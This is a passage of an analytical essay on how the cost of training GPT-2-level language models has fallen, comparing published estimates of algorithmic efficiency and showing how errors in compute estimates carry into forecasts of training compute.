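Karpathy's first replication used llm.c, a program he wrote to train GPT models with as little other software as possible. The run took 24 hours in July 2024 on eight H100s, which together cost $28 an hour. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his write-up, reports his caveats that the program was not yet perfectly tuned and his evaluations were not comprehensive.

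He then moved to nanochat, a small open project that covers every step of building a chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that 12 hours of training slightly outperformed GPT-2. The later times come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, except for the last, which the software company Apidog reports. At $24 an hour for the eight H100s, the nanochat runs cost:

| Run | Hours on eight H100s | Cost | Times cheaper than $43,000 |
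|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c, July 2024 | 24 | $672 | 64 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 12 | $288 | 149 |
| nanochat, 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | 590 |
| nanochat, 3 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | 890 |
| nanochat, 9 March 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | 1,000 |
| nanochat, latest reported record | 1.65 | $40 | 1,090 |

The leaderboard times cover only the training steps, without evaluation or logging.

Karpathy rounded the January result to 600 times cheaper over seven years, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019 to 2024, then by more than 4 a year over the next 18 months. Part of that acceleration may come from a change in the test the models had to pass.

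### What counts as a match

In 2024, Karpathy compared his model with GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. For nanochat, he uses the CORE score, which averages 22 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. OpenAI's original GPT-2 scores 0.256525, and a run has to beat that score to enter the leaderboard.

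CORE is the better criterion because a model can't pass on one unusual strength alone, but the margin over GPT-2 can be small. Karpathy ran the 2.02-hour configuration seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with three below GPT-2's. The average of 0.25714 was only 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, far less than the random variation between runs, so that record shows a tie. The 1.80-hour configuration averaged 0.269 over five runs, a much clearer win.

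### Splitting the fall

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the saving. Hans Gundlach split the fall from 2019 to 2024 into three factors in a 2026 analysis that METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites:

1. Computing power per dollar rose about 10 times. A TPU v3 unit had a peak speed of 420 TFLOP/s and cost $8 an hour, while an H100 had 1,979 TFLOP/s and cost $3.44.
2. Karpathy's run needed about 3 times fewer operations. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens during training, and llm.c matched it with fewer than 30 billion.
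3. The remaining factor, about 2.25, covers better utilisation and any other gain that doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Gundlach's starting cost was $43,000 to $50,000. Dividing that by 10, by 3 and by $672 leaves 2.1 to 2.5.

The hardware factor is too large, though, because it uses the H100's FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. The TPU figure is for 16-bit numbers, and llm.c trained in BF16. With the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and the $3.50 per GPU-hour that Karpathy paid, computing power per dollar rose by a factor of 5.4, so the remaining factor must be larger.

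If the peaks and prices are consistent, the remainder is the ratio of the two runs' utilisation. OpenAI's 32 units could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 9.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11% of that. The llm.c run, with 30 billion tokens, used about 40% of its GPUs' peak capacity, 3.6 times OpenAI's utilisation.

A utilisation of 11% is suspiciously low. OpenAI's software may have been inefficient, or GPT-2 may have trained on more text than Gundlach assumed. Its dataset was 40 gigabytes, about 10.7 billion tokens, and OpenAI made several passes through it without saying how many. Epoch AI considers 12 passes most credible, but its probability distribution has a mean of around 20. *Part 1* (2020), a blog post on training a small GPT-2, gives the length of OpenAI's training run as 800,000 steps. With GPT-2's batches of 512 sequences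 of 1,024 tokens, that would be 39 passes.

| Passes | Training tokens | Reduction in operations by 2024 | GPT-2's utilisation | Remainder (H100's BF16 peak) | Remainder (H100's FP8 peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 billion | 3.3 | 11% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 128 billion | 4.3 | 14% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 213 billion | 7.1 | 24% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 39 | 419 billion | 14 | 46% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Changing the assumed number of passes can therefore be enough to eliminate the remainder. Gundlach chose about 10, partly because 20 gave a remainder below 1, which he considered nonsensical. But a remainder below 1 would only mean that OpenAI ran its TPUs closer to their peak than Karpathy ran his H100s. The step count behind the last row is second-hand and is for the smallest GPT-2, so it deserves little weight. Still, that is the only row where OpenAI's utilisation falls within the usual 30 to 50%.

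Changing the prices can also eliminate the remainder, depending on how the estimator uses them. With Gundlach's factors of 10 and 3, there is no remainder if OpenAI's run cost about $20,000. He acknowledges that the prices and the number of passes could easily be off by a factor of four. In the table, however, a discount on the TPUs would not change the remainder, because it would lower the original cost and the improvement in hardware price by the same factor.

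The fall in cost from GPT-2 to the January 2026 run is easier to break down because nanochat's software recorded the run's training compute, 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which means the GPUs ran at 50% of their BF16 peak. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, the 590-fold fall is the product of a factor of 6.3 from lower hardware prices, 21 from fewer operations and 4.5 from higher utilisation. The run needed fewer operations because its model had only about 730 million parameters outside its token tables, half of GPT-2's size, and trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

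*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a rough guess at the same split, with factors of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data and 2.5 from software optimisation. Algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, twice the reduction in operations calculated above. The two splits agree if GPT-2 made 17 or 18 passes through its data, which is well within the plausible range. Changing the assumed number of passes shifts gains between operations and utilisation but leaves their product at about 94. Excluding gains from cheaper hardware, the cost therefore fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

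### Two years of speedruns

Karpathy changed the model's size, data and software together, so his series can't show how much each contributed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, keeps more of them fixed. Contributors compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on eight H100s in the least time. Training must reach a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 on held-out text from a fixed dataset. The competition started from Karpathy's llm.c version of that model.

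METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Gundlach had AI models estimate the compute of each record and found that the number of operations fell about 28-fold, while everything else contributed only a factor of 1.1. Spread over seven years, the 28-fold drop gives his rate of algorithmic progress at fixed data and model size, about 1.6 times a year.

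That calculation spreads the gains over the seven years since GPT-2. A 31-fold gain over the 22 months of records would be more than 6-fold per year. Seven years is the more sensible choice, because contributors spent much of the competition adopting ideas that researchers had published long before. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and 1.6 to inventions made in the speedrun. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

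METR also cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that finds nearly the same annual rate, 1.6 to 1.7. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Whitfill's 707 times is a gain in speed on fixed hardware, including faster software, while Gundlach's roughly 75 times is a fall in cost. Gundlach's figure matches $50,000 divided by $672, so it appears to include cheaper hardware and to stop in 2024.

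Because the dataset is fixed, the estimate of 1.6 times a year also leaves out a large source of savings. Karpathy's small llm.c model matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the tokens GPT-2 probably used. Gundlach estimates that including such gains would raise the total to around 300 times, or about 2.2 times a year. He is cautious about calling this progress in data quality, since some of it comes from avoiding repeated passes over the text and choosing a better amount of it.

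### How much the price of an old model proves

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it paid for its TPUs, and the tweet quoted in sharemywin's thread suggested that the company had a special arrangement. An error in the price could badly distort a comparison between two recent models, but it has less effect on an annual rate calculated over seven years. If OpenAI paid half the list price, the total cost fell by a factor of 295 instead of 590, and the annual factor drops from 2.5 to 2.25. At a quarter of the list price, it would still be 2.0.

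Tuning to the benchmark is a more serious problem. The January run trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and CORE consists largely of knowledge and reasoning questions. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, years before CORE existed. Karpathy also tried several replacement datasets for nanochat. Most made the results worse, but one called ClimbMix, along with smaller changes, cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, the largest improvement among the first five leaderboard runs. Choosing data by its effect on the score is a legitimate way to build a better model, but it favours the abilities the score measures. The new models may well be worse than GPT-2 at something CORE doesn't test, such as imitating an internet forum.

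The leaderboard's rules require a change to also work for models of other sizes, which limits narrower kinds of tuning. The speedrun has less protection against such tuning. One of its records gained 9% just from a newer version of PyTorch, and METR attributes about 21 of the 31-fold gain to shallow or moderate changes.

The prices also leave out the research that made the cheap runs possible. Many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, whose contributors Karpathy did not have to pay. From interviews with two of them, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. The 31-fold gain equals about 340 such improvements, or around $850,000 of labour if each cost the same. The resulting run costs 57 cents at $24 an hour. Automating the research also costs money. Prime Intellect had AI agents try to reduce the number of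 training steps in a related speedrun, and they used about 14,000 GPU-hours on newer H200s to go from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At an illustrative $3 an hour, this 2% gain cost $42,000, about as much as OpenAI's whole GPT-2 run.

In a Reddit discussion of the llm.c run, a commenter complained that Karpathy had counted his own time as free and reproduced the model but not the research behind it. The user furrypony2718 replied that the run showed what a technology eventually costs, not what it costs to develop first. That reading is right, and the comparison between final runs is fair because OpenAI's $43,000 also leaves out research.

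It is much less clear whether the rate carries over to frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B took almost 900,000 times as much compute as nanochat's January run. Training on one machine with eight GPUs also avoids the slow connections between servers and the constant hardware failures of large clusters. Some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only for tiny models, as Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said of several, but others have transferred to larger ones. Contributors invented Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, for the speedrun, and the developers of the far larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. An automated research program found the changes behind nanochat's 1.80-hour record by experimenting on a model half as deep, a smaller jump in scale.

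The competition's efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year may also be too low for frontier models, even if many of its tricks never transfer to them. METR cites earlier work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, which a competition between models with 124 million parameters can't measure.

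## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and why published rates differ

Matching GPT-2 became cheaper partly because chips improved and partly because developers found better ways to train. Algorithmic efficiency measures only the second improvement, through the amount of training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a benchmark score that once took 100 units of compute now takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold, which over two years is a factor of 2 a year. Some studies instead report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

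A developer can also use the efficiency gain to train a better model. With 100 units of physical compute and a fourfold gain, it can train a model that would once have taken 400 units, so the model's effective compute is 400 units.

By published estimates, the compute needed for a given language-model capability falls by a factor of about 2 to 60 a year, and the difference compounds quickly. If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, matching it in three years would take about 10²⁴ FLOP at a factor of 2.1 a year, but 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 57. The second figure is roughly what Karpathy used in January 2026 to match GPT-2. The higher rate may be correct for a short period, but it is hard to believe as a steady trend.

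### Fitting a trend to published models

The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had published the model's size, the amount of training text and the loss on standard collections of Wikipedia or newspaper text. Then they fitted a scaling law with time added to it:

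loss = A ÷ (N × e^(nt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates n and d measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency rises by a factor of e^(n+d) each year. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a later recalculation with the same central estimate but a wider interval, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

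The trend implies that compute efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution that their data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large, because nobody trained a 2014 design on the enormous amount of compute needed to observe one.

The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Parker Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens if this is false. If the models with the most training data in a given year tend to have worse methods, extra data looks less useful than it is, and some of the improvement it brings is wrongly attributed to the passage of time. Whitfill compared the fitted benefit of data with experiments that hold the method fixed, and his first estimate is that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.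 Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years, equivalent to efficiency growing 1.12 times a year. The correction is rough, but it is far larger than the original error range allows for.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with benchmark scores. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using S-shaped curves like those Epoch AI uses for imputation. The fit gives every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then split capability into two parts:

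capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much more compute helps when the method is held fixed, and b measures the quality of the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from 12 models in three Llama families, since models within a family share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

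The result is very sensitive to k, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. With the yearly rise in b held at 0.297, a k of 0.12 gives a rate of 12 times a year, and a k of 0.20 gives 4.4. The full calculation also re-estimates b for each family, and the overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. Whitfill objects to the same weakness in the earlier study, because an estimate that understates the effect of more compute or data overstates the effect of better methods.

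### Retraining the old designs

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small transformers, the design behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2.

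Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped. Including published estimates for changes the team did not test, such as mixture-of-experts models and better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found a likely explanation, which is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run.

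Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The second row refers to a correction to the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used their model Chinchilla to show that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more in larger runs.

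A factor of 3,360 over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap to the earlier study at a factor of 6.5, but they compare their 11-year total with the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for nine years. At the earlier study's rate of 2.83 times a year, the total over 11 years would be about 93,000, and the gap would be a factor of 28. The annual rates, 2.1 and 2.8, are the better comparison.

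The experiments were also small, which is a serious weakness. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352 figure depends on extrapolating a line by more than five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. This supports their ranking of the innovations more than the exact total. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better, since nobody has put as much work into scaling LSTMs as into scaling transformers.

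If efficiency gains depend on scale, no single annual rate applies to every developer. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year. The rate also depends on which older method is the reference. For example, a developer might train the same mixture-of-experts design every year while increasing compute 4.1-fold annually, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues assume. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, or about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, even though the design never changed. There would be no gain relative to an ordinary dense transformer, over which the design has a constant twofold advantage.

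*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this into a simple model. Economists would normally write capability as C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and calculate A as C ÷ T. The paper considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 1,000. With 10 units of compute, capability is 100, and the usual calculation gives an algorithm quality of 10. With 100 units, capability is 10,000 and the calculated quality is 100. Measured algorithmic progress is tenfold, although the algorithms never changed. If compute then stayed at 100, further improvements to A would not raise capability. The paper calls the evidence against the usual model conclusive, which is too strong given how far Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

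A University of Chicago group's review of past innovations also provides evidence that large gains need large runs. The group found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important innovations, as described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

### The first model to reach a level and the cheapest to follow

Some published rates are much higher because they measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly others reach a given capability with less compute after one model has reached it. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much the best models would improve from better methods if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because the models that use less compute already exist.

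Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis covers about 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025 and works as follows:

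1. Choose a minimum index score, such as 30.
2. List the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed.
3. Fit a line through the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope gives the annual fall.
4. Repeat this for every fifth point on the index and combine the slopes.

The median estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold per year. The average, with a subjective weight for each threshold, is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Results for individual thresholds vary widely: 8.6-fold per year for a score of 20, 210 for 25, 17 for 30, 30,000 for 45 and 2.1 for 50. The median is the better summary because leaving out the threshold of 45 barely changes it but lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25.

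The line for 45 begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less than a tenth of the compute. The gap probably reflects xAI using a lot of compute for the result it got, rather than Anthropic discovering a tenfold improvement in that week. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that this claim had been wrong. He still considered the estimates too high, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

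Distillation is one reason to expect catch-up to be faster, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached. It helps the first developer to reach that level much less. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But a developer who didn't already have BERT would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's training compute.

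Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis for this reason. Putting them back changed the rate from 6 to 5, so distillation doesn't obviously explain the gap between their result and Scher's. The test is weak, though, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a method very close to Scher's on their own data, in an appendix that he quotes. They got a median of 10 and a range from 2 to 400, and considered the method unreliable.

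Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴. Shah forecast 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, so the two disagreed much less about the next year than their argument suggested. The date has passed, but neither seems to have published a check of the forecasts.

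### What each rate holds fixed

| Study | Held fixed | Models compared | First to reach a level, or cheapest later | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss | 231 published models, 2012–2023 | Neither: average trend | About 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss and training data | Old and new designs, retrained at small scale | Neither: old against new at equal loss | 2.1 at 2023 scale, about 1.3 at 10¹⁶ FLOP |
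| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score from benchmarks | Models with known compute, excluding distilled ones | First | 6 |
| Scher | Benchmark index score | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | Cheapest later | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) |

None of the four holds model size fixed. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes both model size and data, and its rate is only about 1.6. This makes sense because a developer who can change the data, model size and post-training has more ways to save compute than one who can change only the design.

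The studies also cover different years. The two that measure loss stop in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. Those rates include the effect of more compute, so they don't prove that efficiency sped up, but progress in 2025 may well have been faster than the average since 2012.

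The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year across all training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The review's author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 and Rosetta Stone studies, says his guess could easily change from day to day.

### Better data and tuned benchmarks

Ho himself found 10 times a year suspicious. It implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, and V3's architecture doesn't look different enough from GPT-2's to explain that. At that rate, matching V3 with 2019 methods would have taken about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than the estimate for Grok 4. At 2.1 times a year, it would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

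Better data could explain part of the fall in required compute. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate synthetic text aimed at particular skills and spend billions of dollars on training data and tasks. The 2024 study can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because either could reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets in which most older datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the makers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. They ran no experiments on data themselves, which could account for much of the difference between their rate of 2.1 and the higher rates, particularly on benchmarks, where developers can choose training text that resembles the test.

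Scher's index also favours newer models because it gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Developers in 2023 hardly trained for such tasks, so older models score badly on them and a newer model can overtake those models with little compute. Ho thinks tuning to benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical of high rates, because newer models also improve on other tasks.

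Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model that the same company released seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year. But it was more expensive to run, because it cost about the same per token and generated far more tokens per answer. Scher argues that this hardly matters for judging dangerous uses, because one attempt costs little. It matters a great deal to a company choosing a model to serve millions of customers.

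Rates estimated from the same data can differ depending on the score chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu showed this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is a 2.9-fold fall each year. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a fall of about 250,000-fold each year. The second rate is based on only a few models over a short period, because models had only recently reached 88%.

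### Errors in the compute estimates

All the studies of published models depend on figures for compute or its components, many of which come from outside estimators. How much an error in these figures distorts the calculated rate depends mainly on the length of the period. If an estimator understates the later model's compute by a factor of 3, the rate rises by about 10% when the two models are 11 years apart, but more than sixfold when they are seven months apart.

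Scher's method is also biased because it selects the model with the lowest estimated compute. Suppose ten models took the same compute, and each estimate has the error that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" label (90% within a factor of 3). The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be almost 3 times too low. For the "Likely" label, it will be about 8 times too low. Overestimates mostly drop out because the method uses only the lowest estimate. As more models come out, the lowest estimate will tend to fall even if efficiency stays the same.

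An early version of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 200-fold a year. He traced this high rate to wrong entries in Epoch AI's database, including those for Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Correcting a few entries lowered the rate to about 60-fold. He checked by hand the models that most affected the result, so obvious mistakes probably no longer drive it, but ordinary estimation error remains.

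Estimates for closed models can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by outside estimates, took a fifth of the compute to train. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho calls such cases dubious outliers. Scher's main result excludes compute estimates rated below "Likely", which removes Grok 4. This makes the result more reliable but also removes many leading models, including the first to reach some of the thresholds.

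### Compute multipliers

Developers could settle some of these questions, since they know their own compute and can retrain old designs at large scale. Their public claims are much less precise than the outside studies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's safety policy gave an "informal estimate" of 3 times a year for improvements after pre-training, with no supporting reasoning. Amodei's factor of 4 a year, used above to judge DeepSeek-V3, included better hardware. Scher quotes an OpenAI post that gives 40 times a year as a reasonable estimate for the fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence, but in the context of the price of using models, not training them.

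In a November 2026 video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, co-founder Tom Brown attributed part of the company's advantage in compute to its rate of discovering "compute multipliers", its term for efficiency gains. Willison (2026) published extracts from his transcript of the video. Anthropic multiplies its physical capacity by these gains to get its "total effective compute". It says that the multipliers "stack", and it expects Claude to discover more of them by itself.

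The video mentions a fourfold multiplier, but only as an example. The extracts don't give the number of multipliers, their combined size or an annual rate. They also don't name the capability held fixed or the older method used as the baseline. As the comparison with LSTMs showed, the choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Anthropic was selling shares, so it had an interest in making its advantage sound large.

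The claim that multipliers stack also needs evidence. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, gains that should have multiplied to 21.7x came to only 7.9x. If Anthropic's gains overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, multipliers with a product of 4x would together deliver about 2.5x. Anthropic may avoid overstating the total by testing its changes in combination, but the extracts don't include how it measures them. A gain may also disappear in a larger run. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training at OpenAI, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale.

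Outsiders' own estimates are too imprecise to replace the missing figures. To detect a fourfold gain between two Claude models, they would need to know the compute of both to well within a factor of 4. The estimate calculated earlier from Anthropic's accounts for its largest model of mid-2026 spans a factor of 26. Anthropic could make its claim testable by publishing the FLOP and scores of two large runs, one using its older methods and one using its newer ones.

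## How errors in compute estimates carry into forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters are usually interested in how fast training compute has grown across many models, and what would follow if it kept growing, rather than in the compute of one model. They typically fit a growth rate to the estimates, judge how long that growth can last, and multiply the projected compute by expected gains in algorithmic efficiency. They then convert the resulting effective compute into a measure of capability. Some errors in the estimates cancel out in this process, and others compound.

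### Where the factor of 5 comes from

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, using models that were among the largest when they came out. In *Trends in AI* (2026), it estimates that training compute for language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

To see what drives the growth, Epoch AI split it into three parts for the largest models since 2018:

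| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly for these models, because developers don't report all three figures for every model. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1, but only 22 models had usable utilisation figures.

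Each part of the growth in training compute has its own limits. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. By its figures, run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. Without that, compute growth of 5 times a year would drop to 3.6 times. The largest runs may have already stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 100 days for the largest run, based on GPT-4 and Grok 3, which came out almost two years apart.

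The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If run length stays constant, training compute that grows 5 times a year requires double the share of the world's chips each year. This could go on for several years, since 100,000 H100s were less than 1% of the chips operating at the end of 2025, but training runs have to compete with every other use of those chips.

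Money seems to be a less immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders had partial guarantees from Broadcom or Google, which profit from the sale of the chips, so the case shows what investors will fund when a strong supplier backs the borrower. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for chips had no such guarantee, and it carried a higher interest rate.

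### What an error does to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a developer will first train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, is a convenient starting point. The remaining factor is 200, and at 5 times a year it takes ln 200 ÷ ln 5, or 3.3 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | First run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Growth of 5 times a year | October 2028 |
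| Growth of 6 times a year | June 2028 |
| Growth of 4 times a year | May 2029 |
| Every estimate is three times too high | June 2029 |
| Runs stop getting longer (3.6 times a year) | September 2029 |
| Estimates were right in 2020 but drifted to three times too high by 2025 | January 2030 |

If every estimate is three times too high, correcting them lowers the fitted line but doesn't change its slope, which is the growth rate. If compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast date for reaching a given level of compute moves by ln 3 ÷ ln 5 of a year, or about eight months. Forecasters can therefore use estimates that would be far too rough for judging a single model.

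An error that changes over time distorts a forecast more because it also alters the slope. In the last row, true growth was only 4.1 times a year, so the forecast starts too high and rises too steeply. This kind of drift is plausible because developers disclosed much more in 2020 than in 2025, and estimators switched methods as disclosure declined.

Uncertainty about the growth rate has a larger effect on longer forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models when it was written. If compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years. Over the same period, a factor of 4 each year would give about 380 times as much compute, and a factor of 6 would give about 2,200 times as much.

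Even the eight-month error can disappear in a forecast of capability. If every compute estimate is three times too high, so is the estimated compute needed for each level of capability. The two errors cancel if the forecaster uses the same data to fit both the growth of compute over time and the relationship between compute and capability. The constant error matters mainly for thresholds set in absolute FLOP, such as those in laws.

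Efficiency gains compound, just as compute growth does. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, the gain after three years is 27-fold. If it falls by a factor of 6, the gain is 216-fold, eight times as much. With training compute growing 5-fold annually, effective compute rises by a factor of 3,375 in the first case and 27,000 in the second. The slower case would need another nine months to reach 27,000. Two forecasters who use these different rates may not disagree much about the future, because they also disagree about how fast efficiency improved in the past.

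### Several histories that fit the same data

Training compute and algorithms improved together for years, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed. A forecaster who believes in fast efficiency gains must also believe that effective compute grew very quickly in the past, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute added less capability.

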